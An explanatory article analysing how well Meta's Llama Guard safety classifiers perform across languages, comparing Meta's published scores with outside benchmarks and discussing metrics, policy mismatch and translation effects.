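# How well Llama Guard works across languages and cultures

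## What Llama Guard does and how its performance in a language is measured

Llama Guard is a family of models from Meta that label the text of a chatbot conversation as safe or unsafe. Developers run it alongside a chatbot to filter users' messages, the chatbot's answers, or both. A separate model that does this is called a guard model. Llama Guard is open-weight, which means anyone who accepts Meta's license can download it, run it on their own machines and train it further. The first version, released in December 2023, was for English. Since version 3, released in July 2024, Meta has named eight supported languages: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai.

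Chatbots converse in far more languages than that. Meta trained Muse Glimmer, an open model it released in August 2026, on data from more than 100 languages. In the model card (the technical description published with a model) on Hugging Face's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* page, Meta strongly recommends deploying it with additional guardrails. A developer who chose Llama Guard as the guardrail for a Bengali or Korean service would be using it in a language Meta doesn't vouch for.

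### How Llama Guard reaches a verdict

Llama Guard is a large language model, like the chatbot it checks. Meta trained it further on labeled conversations. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) turned the labeling task into an instruction for the model to follow. Each input contains an instruction to check either the user's or the chatbot's messages, a numbered list of hazard categories, the conversation, and a description of the output format. The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe". If the output is "unsafe", a second line lists the codes of the violated categories, such as S1,S2.

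In one example, a user asks, "How do you buy a tiger in America?", and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the answer is unsafe and falls under the category of criminal planning. Judging the question is called prompt classification, and judging the answer is called response classification. The same model does both, with slightly different wording in the instruction. Meta's documentation for Llama Guard 4 requires developers to leave out the chatbot's answer when they check a prompt, and to include both messages when they check an answer, because the question supplies context.

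Developers can use Llama Guard to check prompts, answers, or both. In some of Meta's internal tests, filtering prompts cut safety violations more than filtering answers did, and also made the whole system refuse more often. Meta reports this in the Llama Guard 4 model card, which Hugging Face reproduces on its *Llama Guard 4 12B* page.

Developers can also use a score instead of Llama Guard's one-word verdict. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) before it outputs one. Meta uses the probability of the first token as the "unsafe" score, according to the Llama Guard 3 card on Microsoft's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* page, and developers can choose the score at which to block a message. A threshold of 0.5 gives roughly the same result as the one-word verdict, while lowering it to 0.2 catches more harm but raises more false alarms.

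The choice of threshold could matter a lot across languages. If Llama Guard gave harmful Thai text lower scores than equally harmful English text, using one threshold for both would miss more harmful text in Thai, even if the model ranked the Thai messages in the right order. A team with enough labeled Thai examples could fix this by setting a separate Thai threshold. Testers can't tell whether that would work if they record only the words "safe" and "unsafe".

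### Versions and languages

Meta built each version on a Llama model from the same period. The "B" in the names stands for billions of parameters, a rough measure of a model's size.

| Version | Released | Base model | Hazard categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | December 2023 | Llama 2 7B | 6 |
| Llama Guard 2 | April 2024 | Llama 3 8B | 11 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | July 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 14 |
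| Llama Guard 3 1B | 2024, with Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.2 1B | 13 |
| Llama Guard 3 11B Vision | 2024, with Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.2 Vision | 13 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout, cut down | 14 |

Inan and colleagues fine-tuned the first version entirely on English, using a base model trained mostly on English, and gave no guarantee for other languages. Version 2 stayed with English, the only language tagged on the model card mirrored at *Meta-Llama-Guard-2-8B* (2024). Featherless AI's *meta-llama/Meta-Llama-Guard-2-8B* page describes this version as having 11 categories.

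Meta added multilingual conversations to the training data for Llama Guard 3 8B, released on July 23, 2024, according to There's AI For That's *Llama Guard 3* listing. To reduce false alarms, Meta also added harmless prompts in several languages that chatbots tend to refuse.

Two more models followed that year. The 1B model is for phones and other small devices. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024) describes a version compressed to 440 megabytes that ran on an ordinary Android processor. The vision model handles prompts that combine text with an image (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024, *Llama Guard 3 Vision*). Both models have 13 categories, according to Microsoft's *Llama-Guard-3-1B* and *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision* pages.

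Llama Guard 4 was released on April 29, 2025, according to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* page. It handles text and images, and Meta trained it on additional multilingual data, some by expert annotators and some translated from English. Meta's description of its language coverage is a little confusing. In the model card, Meta says the model can classify text in the same languages as Llama Guard 3. In the documentation, under the heading on images, Meta writes that the model "has been optimized for English-language text" and leaves developers to test other languages. The English restriction most likely applies to prompts with images, but the wording is loose, and a developer could fairly read it as a broader warning.

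As of December 2026, Llama Guard 4 still appears to be the newest version. In August 2026, the menu of Meta's developer documentation, shown on the *Llama Prompt Guard 2* page, listed Llama Guard 4 and no successor. Meta's newer chat models belong to a different family, Muse. Meta announced the latest open-weight Muse model in October, in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

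### Supported languages and resource levels

The "supported" languages are the ones Meta vouches for, but the software doesn't block others. Given a message in Swahili, which is unsupported, Llama Guard outputs a verdict in the same format as for English, with no warning. The verdict may well be right, since the base model was probably trained on some Swahili.

Researchers usually sort languages differently, by how much text exists to train models on. Two common measures are a language's share of a large web crawl and the number of labeled data sets in that language. English, Chinese and German count as high-resource on nearly any measure, and Swahili and Bengali typically count as low-resource. The cut-offs vary between studies, so the same language can be medium-resource in one and low-resource in another. The number of speakers is a poor guide to a language's category, as Bengali has well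 over 200 million.

Meta's list of supported languages leaves out Chinese, Japanese and Russian, which have abundant text, but includes Hindi and Thai, which have much less. A study that finds poor results in "unsupported languages" may therefore be grouping Russian with Swahili, even though Llama Guard could fail in each for quite different reasons.

### The hazard categories

Meta took thirteen of the fourteen categories in Llama Guard 3 and 4 from the taxonomy of MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, hoping that a shared list would make guard models easier to compare. Meta added the fourteenth, abuse of code interpreters (tools that run the code a chatbot writes).

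The first four categories cover crimes: violent crimes (S1), non-violent crimes such as fraud, theft and hacking (S2), sex-related crimes (S3) and child sexual exploitation (S4). The next nine cover defamation (S5), specialized financial, medical or legal advice (S6), privacy (S7), intellectual property (S8), indiscriminate weapons such as nerve gas (S9), hate (S10), suicide and self-harm (S11), erotica (S12) and false information about how elections work (S13). S14 covers code interpreter abuse.

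Several hazard definitions depend on the law without specifying a country. The card on Microsoft's site refers to "unlawful" violence, unlicensed firearms and regulated substances. It also places prostitution under S3, although prostitution is legal in Germany, whose language Llama Guard supports. Meta warns that assessing defamation, intellectual property and elections may require factual, up-to-date knowledge, and recommends more complex systems where those hazards matter a lot. Local harms that fit none of the fourteen categories have no code unless a developer writes one.

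Developers can write their own list of harm categories, because the list is part of the input. Inan and colleagues trained the first version of Llama Guard to follow whatever list it receives. For some training examples, they deleted the violated categories from the list and changed the correct label to "safe", so that the model would learn to ignore harms not on the list. They then tested it on OpenAI's moderation test set, which follows OpenAI's policy. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarizes performance over all thresholds and has a maximum of 1. Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its original categories and 0.847 with OpenAI's. Adding descriptions with two to four examples per category raised the score to 0.872, above the 0.856 of OpenAI's tool.

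Those gains are modest and come from a model fine-tuned only on English. They are not evidence that a category written for Thai law would work on Thai text.

Even the default list has more than one wording. Under S3, the template in Meta's documentation for Llama Guard 3 lists "lewd conduct" where the model card lists prostitution. The template's hate category includes content that perpetuates negative stereotypes, which the card does not mention. Meta also offers a short form with only the category names. Two research teams that both report using the default categories may therefore have given the model somewhat different policies.

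### Recall, false positives and the trouble with F1

Four measures recur in tests of guard models. Recall is the share of truly unsafe items that the model flags, so low recall means missed harm. The false positive rate is the share of truly safe items that the model wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly unsafe. F1 combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either of the two is low:

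$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Researchers like F1 because it is a single number, but it also depends on how many unsafe items the test set contains. A guard model with a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.05 would get different F1 scores on two test sets of 200 items each if one set contained more unsafe items than the other.

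| | 100 unsafe, 100 safe | 20 unsafe, 180 safe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe items flagged | 80 | 16 |
| Unsafe items missed | 20 | 4 |
| Safe items wrongly flagged | 5 | 9 |
| Precision | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

The model is equally good in both columns, and only the mix of harmful and harmless messages differs. If the left column were a French test and the right column a Hindi one, a careless reader would conclude that the model is much worse at Hindi. A useless filter that flags every message would get an F1 of 0.67 on the first set and 0.18 on the second.

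F1 scores from different test sets are therefore not directly comparable. Within a test set that has every item translated into every language, the mix of safe and unsafe items stays the same, so it doesn't distort comparisons between languages. Recall and the false positive rate don't depend on the mix, so they are better for comparisons, though they still depend on how hard the items are. AUPRC, like F1, tends to fall as unsafe items become rarer.

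Real traffic is mostly harmless, so most of a guard model's errors there are false positives. If one message in a thousand is unsafe, then out of 100,000 messages the same guard model would catch 80 of the 100 unsafe ones and wrongly flag 4,995 of the rest. Even a rise in the false positive rate from 0.05 to 0.10 in some language would block about 5,000 more harmless messages from its speakers.

### Three reasons for a low score outside English

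If a study found that Llama Guard's recall was 0.85 in English and 0.55 in Swahili, the obvious explanation would be that the model understands Swahili poorly. Meta says in the Llama Guard 3 and 4 model cards that training data may limit the models' multilingual ability. Poor understanding can lower recall, because the model misses threats, and it can also cause false alarms, because the model flags harmless sentences that contain an alarming word. More Swahili training data should help.

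Policy mismatch occurs when a test set defines "unsafe" differently from the policy the model was trained on. It can produce a low score in any language, including English. For example, Llama Guard has no category for plain swearing, so a test that labels swearing as unsafe will record misses where the model followed its policy. A test that defines harm more narrowly than Meta does will record false alarms instead.

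The results of Inan and colleagues show the size of this effect. On prompts from Meta's own test set, Llama Guard had an AUPRC of 0.945, against 0.764 for OpenAI's moderation tool. On OpenAI's test set, Llama Guard scored slightly lower than OpenAI's tool, 0.847 against 0.856. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with its own definition of toxicity, Llama Guard fell to 0.626 but still beat both rival tools. Some of that last drop may reflect harder items or a different mix, so it shouldn't all be attributed to policy. But the same model's score fell from 0.945 to 0.626 between test sets, a difference as large as many that people would readily attribute to language.

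The test itself can also be at fault. Many multilingual test sets are translated from English and keep the English labels. If a Swahili translation turns a slur into a neutral word, the item becomes harmless but is still labeled "unsafe", so a correct verdict counts as a miss. Untranslated items can also be mislabeled if the annotators don't know the slang.

Running the same items in English with the same category list helps separate some of these causes. A policy mismatch should lower the English score as well, so it can't easily explain a gap between two versions of the same text. Swahili speakers can then reread the misses to judge whether the remaining gap comes from the model or the translation. Tests written from scratch in a local language have no English original, but researchers can carefully translate the missed items into English and run them again. If the model still labels a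 clearly translated threat as safe, better Swahili comprehension would not have fixed the miss.

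## Meta's own tests in the supported languages

Meta has published two main sets of results for Llama Guard outside English, both from test sets it keeps in-house. It reported scores for each of seven languages for version 3 in 2024, but only an average over those seven for version 4 in 2025.

### Llama Guard 3, language by language

For the English training data, Meta had Llama 2 and Llama 3 answer prompts from the public hh-rlhf dataset. For the other languages, it collected additional single- and multi-turn conversations between people and chatbots, some from humans and some synthetic. The card on Microsoft's site doesn't list amounts per language, so it is unclear whether Thai had as much training data as French.

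Meta then used its multilingual test set to compare Llama Guard 3 8B with its predecessor and OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT-4 received the MLCommons hazard categories in its instructions but no examples. The scores below combine prompt and response classification. FPR is the false positive rate.

| Language | Llama Guard 2: F1 | FPR | Llama Guard 3: F1 | FPR | GPT-4: F1 | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
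| French | 0.911 | 0.012 | 0.943 | 0.036 | 0.795 | 0.157 |
| German | 0.795 | 0.062 | 0.877 | 0.032 | 0.691 | 0.123 |
| Hindi | 0.832 | 0.062 | 0.871 | 0.050 | 0.709 | 0.206 |
| Italian | 0.681 | 0.039 | 0.873 | 0.038 | 0.753 | 0.204 |
| Portuguese | 0.845 | 0.032 | 0.860 | 0.060 | 0.738 | 0.207 |
| Spanish | 0.876 | 0.001 | 0.875 | 0.023 | 0.711 | 0.169 |
| Thai | 0.822 | 0.078 | 0.834 | 0.030 | 0.688 | 0.168 |

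Italian scores improved most, from 0.681 to 0.873, while Spanish and Thai scores barely changed. False positives rose in French, Portuguese and Spanish, even though Meta had added harmless prompts to the training data to reduce them. Llama Guard 2 was meant for English but scored 0.911 in French, so much of the multilingual ability probably came from the base model rather than the new data.

Llama Guard 3 beat GPT-4 in every language, with far fewer false alarms. But the comparison favored Llama Guard, because Meta trained it on its own interpretation of the categories and tested it on labels that followed the same interpretation, while GPT-4 had only the written definitions.

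### The missed answers

The most useful multilingual figures on the card are in a table comparing Llama Guard 3 with a compressed version that takes up about 40% less space. Meta published precision, recall and false positive rates for both versions to show that compression does little damage. These are the only recall figures on the card.

| Task | Recall | FPR | Recall after compression |
|---|---|---|---|
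| Prompts, English | 0.943 | 0.057 | 0.939 |
| Prompts, other languages | 0.899 | 0.054 | 0.892 |
| Answers, English | 0.931 | 0.040 | 0.925 |
| Answers, other languages | 0.805 | 0.033 | 0.785 |

On Meta's own test, Llama Guard 3 missed about 7% of unsafe answers in English and about 20% in the other languages. The gap was much smaller for unsafe prompts, of which it missed roughly 6% in English and 10% in the other languages. A developer who uses Llama Guard only to check the chatbot's answers is therefore relying on it where its multilingual performance is weakest. Compressing the model also lowers recall on answers more in the other languages (by two percentage points) than in English (by 0.6).

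The same table makes it possible to estimate what happened to recall in single languages. The precision, recall and false positive rates fit together only if the multilingual test sets held a little under two safe items for every unsafe one. Writing *k* for that ratio, the definition of F1 can be rearranged to give recall:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{F_1\,(1 + k \cdot \text{FPR})}{2 - F_1}$$

Meta doesn't publish the mix of safe and unsafe items in each language's test set. If the mix was the same in every language, recall in Italian rose from about 0.55 in version 2 to 0.83 in version 3, while recall in Thai fell from about 0.80 to 0.75. The slightly better Thai F1 would then come entirely from fewer false alarms, and version 3 would miss more harmful Thai text than version 2. The Thai result doesn't depend much on the exact mix, because recall fell as long as the Thai set had more than about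 one safe item for every two unsafe ones. These are estimates from rounded figures, but a team upgrading a Thai service would want to check whether recall drops.

### The 1B model and two unsupported languages

Meta made the 1B model by cutting down a small Llama model and training it to reproduce the 8B model's output probabilities. The 1B model card, reproduced in the documentation for the PaddleNLP software library, gives scores for the 1B and 8B models, including scores in Vietnamese and Indonesian, which Meta doesn't list as supported.

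| Language | 1B: F1 | 1B: FPR | Difference in F1 from 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.899 | 0.090 | −0.040 |
| French | 0.939 | 0.012 | −0.004 |
| German | 0.845 | 0.036 | −0.032 |
| Italian | 0.897 | 0.111 | +0.024 |
| Spanish | 0.837 | 0.083 | −0.038 |
| Portuguese | 0.763 | 0.114 | −0.097 |
| Hindi | 0.680 | 0.057 | −0.191 |
| Thai | 0.749 | 0.078 | −0.085 |
| Indonesian (unsupported) | 0.875 | 0.083 | −0.040 |
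| Vietnamese (unsupported) | 0.723 | 0.130 | −0.167 |

Shrinking the model costs almost nothing in French and a great deal in Hindi. Both count as supported languages for the 1B model, so the word covers F1 scores from 0.680 to 0.939. (The English row isn't quite comparable with the rest, because the 8B figure behind it matches the score for answers alone.)

The 8B model scored 0.915 in Indonesian and 0.890 in Vietnamese, higher than in any supported language in the earlier table except French. The mix of items may differ between languages, so the exact order means little. Still, Llama Guard evidently doesn't always score best in the languages Meta supports.

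### Llama Guard 3 as part of a whole system

If a chatbot refuses most harmful requests itself, its guard model can miss a fair amount of harm without much reaching the user. Meta also tested the two together. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that, on an internal benchmark, Meta's largest Llama 3 model with Llama Guard was at least as safe as two competing systems in each supported language.

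That result matters most to someone who deploys the same two models together, but it is weak evidence of how well Llama Guard works by itself. If a chatbot refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests in Hindi, the filter has only five bad answers to catch, and missing one barely changes the total. A developer who used the same filter with a less careful chatbot would depend on it much more.

### Llama Guard 4

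For Llama Guard 4, Meta reported results only for response classification. The figures below appear in Hugging Face's release-day post (2025). Meta gave each score with its change from Llama Guard 3, so subtracting the change gives the older model's score on the same test.

| | Llama Guard 4: recall | FPR | F1 | Llama Guard 3, implied: recall | FPR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 69% | 11% | 61% | 65% | 14% | 53% |
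| Seven other languages | 43% | 3% | 51% | 45% | 4% | 51% |

Llama Guard 4 missed 57% of the unsafe answers outside English. Its performance on text improved only in English. In the other languages, recall was two points lower than the previous version's and F1 was unchanged, despite the extra multilingual training data.

Meta's recall figures from 2024 and 2025 aren't directly comparable because the test changed. The same model, Llama Guard 3, had a recall outside English of 80.5% on the old test and 45% on the new one. Its recall in English went from 93.1% to 65%. The new test is evidently much harder or scored differently, but Meta doesn't explain what it changed. The fair comparison is between the two models on the new test, where their recall outside English is close, at 45% for Llama Guard 3 and 43% for the 2025 model.

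The gap between 69% and 43% should also be read with care because the two figures are averaged differently. According to the card on Hugging Face, the English figure is an equally weighted average over the thirteen hazard categories, S1 to S13. The multilingual figure is an average over the seven languages, with no mention of balancing the categories within each.

The choice of average can matter a lot. If a model caught 72 of 90 unsafe answers about violent crime and 2 of 10 defamatory answers, its recall would be 74% counting all the answers together, but 50% averaging the two categories. Meta's English figure is an average across categories, while the multilingual one may be closer to a count of all answers together. The true gap is wider than 26 points if the rarer categories are also harder, because weighting categories equally then lowers the English score, and narrower if they are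 easier. The 2024 figures also showed a sizeable gap on answers, so some difference is very likely real, but nobody outside Meta can calculate its size.

The false positive rate is lower outside English (3%) than in English (11%), which suggests that the model may miss harmful text in other languages because it gives that text lower "unsafe" scores. If so, a lower blocking threshold would catch some of the harmful text it misses. Meta publishes results at only one threshold for these languages, so developers would have to test this on their own data.

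### Text that comes with an image

None of these figures covers images accompanied by text in languages such as German, Thai or Hindi, and Meta offers no evidence of how well Llama Guard handles them. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* page for Llama Guard 3 describes the models as multilingual "for text-only prompts", which makes it fairly clear that Meta's advice to use English with Llama Guard 4 applies only to text that accompanies an image.

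### What a private test set can show

Meta labeled its test sets according to its own hazard categories. This removes much of the policy mismatch found in outside tests, so mismatch is a less likely explanation for the low recall in other languages. A private test set also works well for comparing two versions of a model, or a model before and after compression, because both are tested on the same items.

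Nobody outside Meta can check the labels, or see whether the Thai items were translated or are as hard as the French ones. The model cards don't give the number of items per language, so readers can't tell whether a change of 0.012 in Thai is more than noise. And if Meta collected the test and training conversations in much the same way, the scores would overstate how well the model handles real traffic.

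Meta left competing guard models out of the Llama Guard 4 results. Its reason, which NVIDIA reproduces with the card, is that competitors are "typically not aligned with the specific safety policy" that Llama Guard was trained on, so a direct comparison isn't possible. This is a reasonable objection to ranking the models, but a less convincing reason to publish no competitor scores. A competitor's drop from English to Thai would be informative even if its policy differed from Meta's, as long as the policy was the same in both languages. Meta published GPT-4's scores in 2024 despite having the same concern.

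### When Llama Guard is the judge

Researchers also use Llama Guard to grade other models. They send harmful prompts to a chatbot, have Llama Guard label the answers, and report the share labeled safe as the chatbot's safety score. Harmful answers that Llama Guard mistakenly labels safe therefore raise the score.

*LLMs Lost in Translation* (Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2024) introduced M-ALERT, a benchmark with about 15,000 prompts in each of five languages: English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. The study used Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers of some 40 chatbots, and counted a chatbot as safe in a language if at least 99% of its answers passed.

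The recall figures on Meta's card allow a rough calculation of the bias this could introduce. It is not a finding of M-ALERT. Suppose that a chatbot gives truly unsafe answers 10% of the time in every language. The share that Llama Guard flags is the unsafe answers it catches plus the safe ones it wrongly flags:

$$\text{English: } 0.10 \times 0.931 + 0.90 \times 0.040 = 12.9\%$$

$$\text{Other languages: } 0.10 \times 0.805 + 0.90 \times 0.033 = 11.0\%$$

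The chatbot is equally unsafe in every language, but it appears safer outside English. But the card's false positive rates are probably too high for M-ALERT. Google's Gemma 2 passed at least 99% of the time in Spanish, French and Italian, which couldn't happen if the judge wrongly flagged 3% of safe answers. Most of those answers were presumably refusals, which are easy to label. With no false positives, the two shares would be 9.3% and 8.1%, a smaller gap in the same direction.

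A bias of this size could account for part of some M-ALERT results. Mistral Small scored 93.5% in English and between 95.7% and 96.9% in the other four languages. Under the same assumptions, the judge's lower recall would produce a gap of about 0.9 points, less than half of what Friedrich and colleagues found. That is far too small to explain their most striking case, in which Llama 3.1 scored 55% on propaganda prompts in English and 96.5% in German. In their example, the chatbot wrote a fake news article about Donald Trump when asked in English but refused in German. Other chatbots did worse outside English, such as Cohere's Command R, which scored 91.8% in English and 85.0% in Spanish. If the judge misses more harm in Spanish, the true difference is larger than the reported one.

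Friedrich and colleagues checked Llama Guard's judgments against human labels on a random sample. Agreement, measured as the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe answers, was 84%, and they noted that Llama Guard sometimes missed unsafe answers. They reported a single figure for all five languages, so we can't tell from it whether Llama Guard was more lenient in Italian than in English.

The bias matters less when researchers compare two methods within the same languages. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) used Llama Guard as a second judge across ten languages to test whether one safety method let through fewer attacks than another. A lenient judge lowers the counts for both methods, so their ranking may well be correct even if the counts are too low. To compare languages, researchers need people who read each one.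 *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) used the human label whenever a person and the automated judge disagreed about whether a chatbot had refused.

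## What translated and reused public test sets show

Researchers outside Meta can't use its test sets, so most have reused public ones, usually machine-translated English sets. These translated sets cover only harms that the makers of the English originals thought of.

### A small drop on five datasets

Yang, Roth and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity*, ran Llama Guard 3 and three other guard models on user prompts from five datasets. Two of them, RTP-LX (toxic text) and XSafety (prompts for testing chatbots), already existed in many languages. The team put the other three through Google Translate to get Chinese, German, Russian, Arabic, Korean, Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili versions. These are Llama Guard 3's F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100:

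| Dataset | English | Other languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 78.21 | 74.23 | −3.98 |
| Aegis | 68.82 | 63.66 | −5.16 |
| ToxicChat | 46.29 | 42.17 | −4.12 |
| RTP-LX | 49.40 | 45.30 | −4.10 |
| XSafety | 42.65 | 39.38 | −3.27 |

A loss of 3 to 5 points is modest, especially since German is the only one of the eight translation languages that Llama Guard supports. MD-Judge, a guard model built on Mistral 7B, fell from 84.6 to 35.3 on Aegis. Llama Guard 3's results depended far more on the dataset than on the language.

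An average over many languages can hide a sharp drop in one of them. Yang and colleagues broke scores down by resource level for Aegis-Defensive, a further-trained copy of the original, English-only Llama Guard. On ToxicChat, its F1 fell from 63.8 in English to 53.7 in high-resource languages, 45.0 in medium-resource ones and 23.1 in Bengali and Swahili. These scores are weak evidence about version 3, which has a newer base model and multilingual training data.

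The team also tried replacing Llama Guard's default categories with each dataset's own policy. On OpenAI Moderation, Llama Guard 3 gained two to three points in both English and other languages. On RTP-LX, it rose from 49.4 to 60.2 in English but only from 45.3 to 50.2 in other languages. Policy mismatch therefore explains part of the low scores, but fixing it widened the language gap on RTP-LX from 4 points to 10. The mismatch may have hidden some of that gap. If a model misses most items in every language because its policy doesn't cover them, poor comprehension can't lower its score much further.

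### PolyGuard's 17-language benchmark

In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) built a larger test and a guard model, also called PolyGuard. They started from the test portion of WildGuardMix, an English dataset of single exchanges between a user and a chatbot. GPT-4o translated each item, listed possible errors in its translation, and then revised it. The finished test has 29,000 items in 17 languages, including all eight that Llama Guard supports.

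Paid bilingual annotators checked 50 items per language, drawn from the training and test data. They rated the translations 81 out of 100 on average. Their majority verdicts on the English and translated versions almost always matched, scoring 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The same people judged both versions, which makes this result a little less reassuring. The annotators agreed with each other much less, at 0.33 to 0.48 depending on the language. If people disagree this much about what is harmful, a guard model probably needs to learn the dataset's labeling conventions to get a very high score.

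On prompts, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 67.98, against 87.12 for the larger PolyGuard model based on Alibaba's Qwen. On answers, the scores were 65.74 and 74.08. PolyGuard had an advantage because its training data included translations of WildGuardMix's training portion.

In *YuFeng-XGuard*, a report on a guard model from Alibaba, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) later ran the same prompts and published scores by language, which can be used to estimate how much of the gap is due to language. PolyGuard led Llama Guard 3 by 17.5 points on average and by 12.1 points in English alone, so about two-thirds of its lead has nothing to do with other languages.

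Llama Guard 3 also helped make the benchmark by proposing, along with GPT-4o, the harm category for each English item. A larger Llama model settled disagreements. This may partly explain why Llama Guard 3 matched the category labels on answers slightly more often than PolyGuard did (87.2% against 86.7%), though Kumar and colleagues attribute this to Llama Guard usually naming only one category. The benchmark has no low-resource languages because the team couldn't find good enough multilingual models to extend its method to them.

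Llama Guard 3 did best on the translated OpenAI Moderation set, where its F1 of 74.0 outside English was the highest of the eleven systems compared, ahead of 69.5 for the Qwen-based PolyGuard. OpenAI's policy is fairly close to Meta's, and even the first Llama Guard nearly matched OpenAI's own tool on this set. A developer choosing between the two models could consider which test's definition of harm is closer to their own.

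### Why XSafety gives two different answers

Both papers used XSafety, but their results are hard to reconcile.

| F1 on XSafety | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, Yang and colleagues | 42.7 | 39.4 |
| Llama Guard 3, Kumar and colleagues | 60.8 | 25.7 |
| Aegis-Defensive, Yang and colleagues | 67.6 | 73.1 |
| Aegis-Defensive, Kumar and colleagues | 66.6 | 35.5 |
| PolyGuard (Qwen), Kumar and colleagues | 72.1 | 35.3 |

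The labels differ. XSafety's makers wrote it to see whether chatbots give harmful answers, so some of the prompts are innocent by themselves. Yang and colleagues treated every prompt as unsafe. Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o decide which prompts were really unsafe, once with Llama Guard's instructions and once with those of Aegis. (The table shows the first version, and the second gives a similar picture.)

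When every item counts as unsafe, there are no false positives, so recall can be calculated from F1 alone. By the formula used earlier for Meta's scores, Llama Guard 3 flagged about 27% of the English prompts and 25% of the others. Those shares are nearly the same, so poor comprehension seems unlikely to explain its 35-point drop. Aegis-Defensive is an even clearer case, because its score rises outside English with one set of labels and halves with the other. PolyGuard, which was trained on 17 languages, drops about as far as Llama Guard.

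The new labels outside English are the more likely cause. GPT-4o may have judged far fewer of those prompts unsafe, which would lower F1 for any model, or some labels may have ended up on the wrong items. The paper doesn't give label counts by language, so this is a guess. On MultiJail, a smaller set that Kumar's team relabeled in the same way, Llama Guard 3 fell only from 79.9 to 78.1, even though MultiJail includes Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The 35-point drop is therefore weak evidence that Llama Guard itself has a problem with other languages.

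### Text that mixes languages

The papers also differ on code-switching. Yang and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3 an F1 of 80.2 on English prompts, 76.7 on the same prompts in other languages, and 75.3 on versions that mix languages. They describe a significant drop for guard models in general. Kumar and colleagues relabeled the same mixed-language set and found no drop for Llama Guard 3, which scored 79.7 in English and 79.8 on the mixed versions. The set has only about 300 prompts, so a difference of a few points may be noise. In both papers, Llama Guard 3 did well compared with MD-Judge, which lost more than 40 points.

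On Aegis, Llama Guard 3 scored higher on mixed-language text (66.9) than on fully translated text (62.2). This may be because enough of each mixed sentence stays in a language the model handles well. Good results on this test may not carry over to everyday bilingual writing, because stitching several languages together is quite unlike the way a bilingual person in Mumbai mixes Hindi and English.

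### Toxicity in Ukrainian, Thai and Portuguese

In 2024 Patronus AI, a company that evaluates language models, published a 500-sample test in which Llama Guard 3 missed most of the toxic text from several public datasets. Kumar and colleagues reran the test on the full datasets, measuring only recall.

| Recall | Llama Guard 3 | PolyGuard (Qwen) | Aegis-Defensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian toxicity | 9.6% | 65.2% | 62.8% |
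| Thai toxic tweets | 11.5% | 46.5% | 67.3% |
| Portuguese toxic text | 53.8% | 84.3% | 86.5% |
| English toxic text | 40.0% | 85.3% | 80.3% |
| English Jigsaw comments | 27.2% | 83.5% | 79.3% |

Policy mismatch very likely accounts for many of the misses in every row, because Llama Guard has no category for rudeness or swearing. Llama Guard 3 caught only one in nine toxic Thai tweets, even though Thai is a supported language, but it also missed 60% and 73% of the toxic items in the two English sets. On two sets from the same maker, it did better in Portuguese than in English.

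It may not account for all of them. Recall in Thai and Ukrainian is well below either English figure, and Thai is also PolyGuard's worst result, although its training data included Thai. The Thai tweets could be harder to classify, or their labels could be stricter.

Aegis-Defensive has the highest recall in Thai, but Yang and colleagues found that it raised many false alarms in low-resource languages.

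The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, shows how much a change of policy can affect a guard model's score. Its model labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe, and users decide how to treat controversial text. On English prompts from RTP-LX, the 8B version scored 92.1 when controversial items counted as unsafe and 74.8 when they counted as safe. Averaged across 30 less common languages, the scores were 83.9 and 43.9. The choice mattered much more in those languages, probably because the model labeled more of their toxic text controversial. Llama Guard's scores may vary with policy in the same way.

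### Llama Guard 3 and 4, language by language

Llama Guard 3 scores only slightly lower in the European languages it supports than in English. Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, machine-translated six English safety datasets for the security company Repello AI. Llama Guard 3 averaged 84.1 in French, 84.0 in Italian, 83.5 in Spanish and 82.8 in both Portuguese and German. Its mean on the English originals works out at 85.8, two or three points higher. Four of the six datasets contain only unsafe prompts, though, so the averages are a poor measure of false alarms. Bansal and Mishra also tested their own model on eleven low-resource languages but left Llama Guard out because, they said, it doesn't support most of them. It does support one of the eleven, Thai.

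The table below shows scores on PolyGuard's benchmark, which is broader. The prompt scores come from Lin and colleagues, and the answer scores come from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*.

| F1 | Llama Guard 3: prompts | Llama Guard 4: prompts | Llama Guard 3: answers | Llama Guard 4: answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.7 | 66.4 |
| French | 70.9 | 63.3 | 67.1 | 55.4 |
| Spanish | 70.9 | 65.9 | 67.2 | 55.3 |
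| Italian | 68.5 | 61.8 | 66.4 | 53.3 |
| Russian | 69.3 | 64.4 | 69.2 | 55.5 |
| Chinese | 67.9 | 62.5 | 62.8 | 56.0 |
| Korean | 66.4 | 63.0 | 64.0 | 51.9 |
| Japanese | 64.0 | 59.9 | 65.8 | 49.6 |
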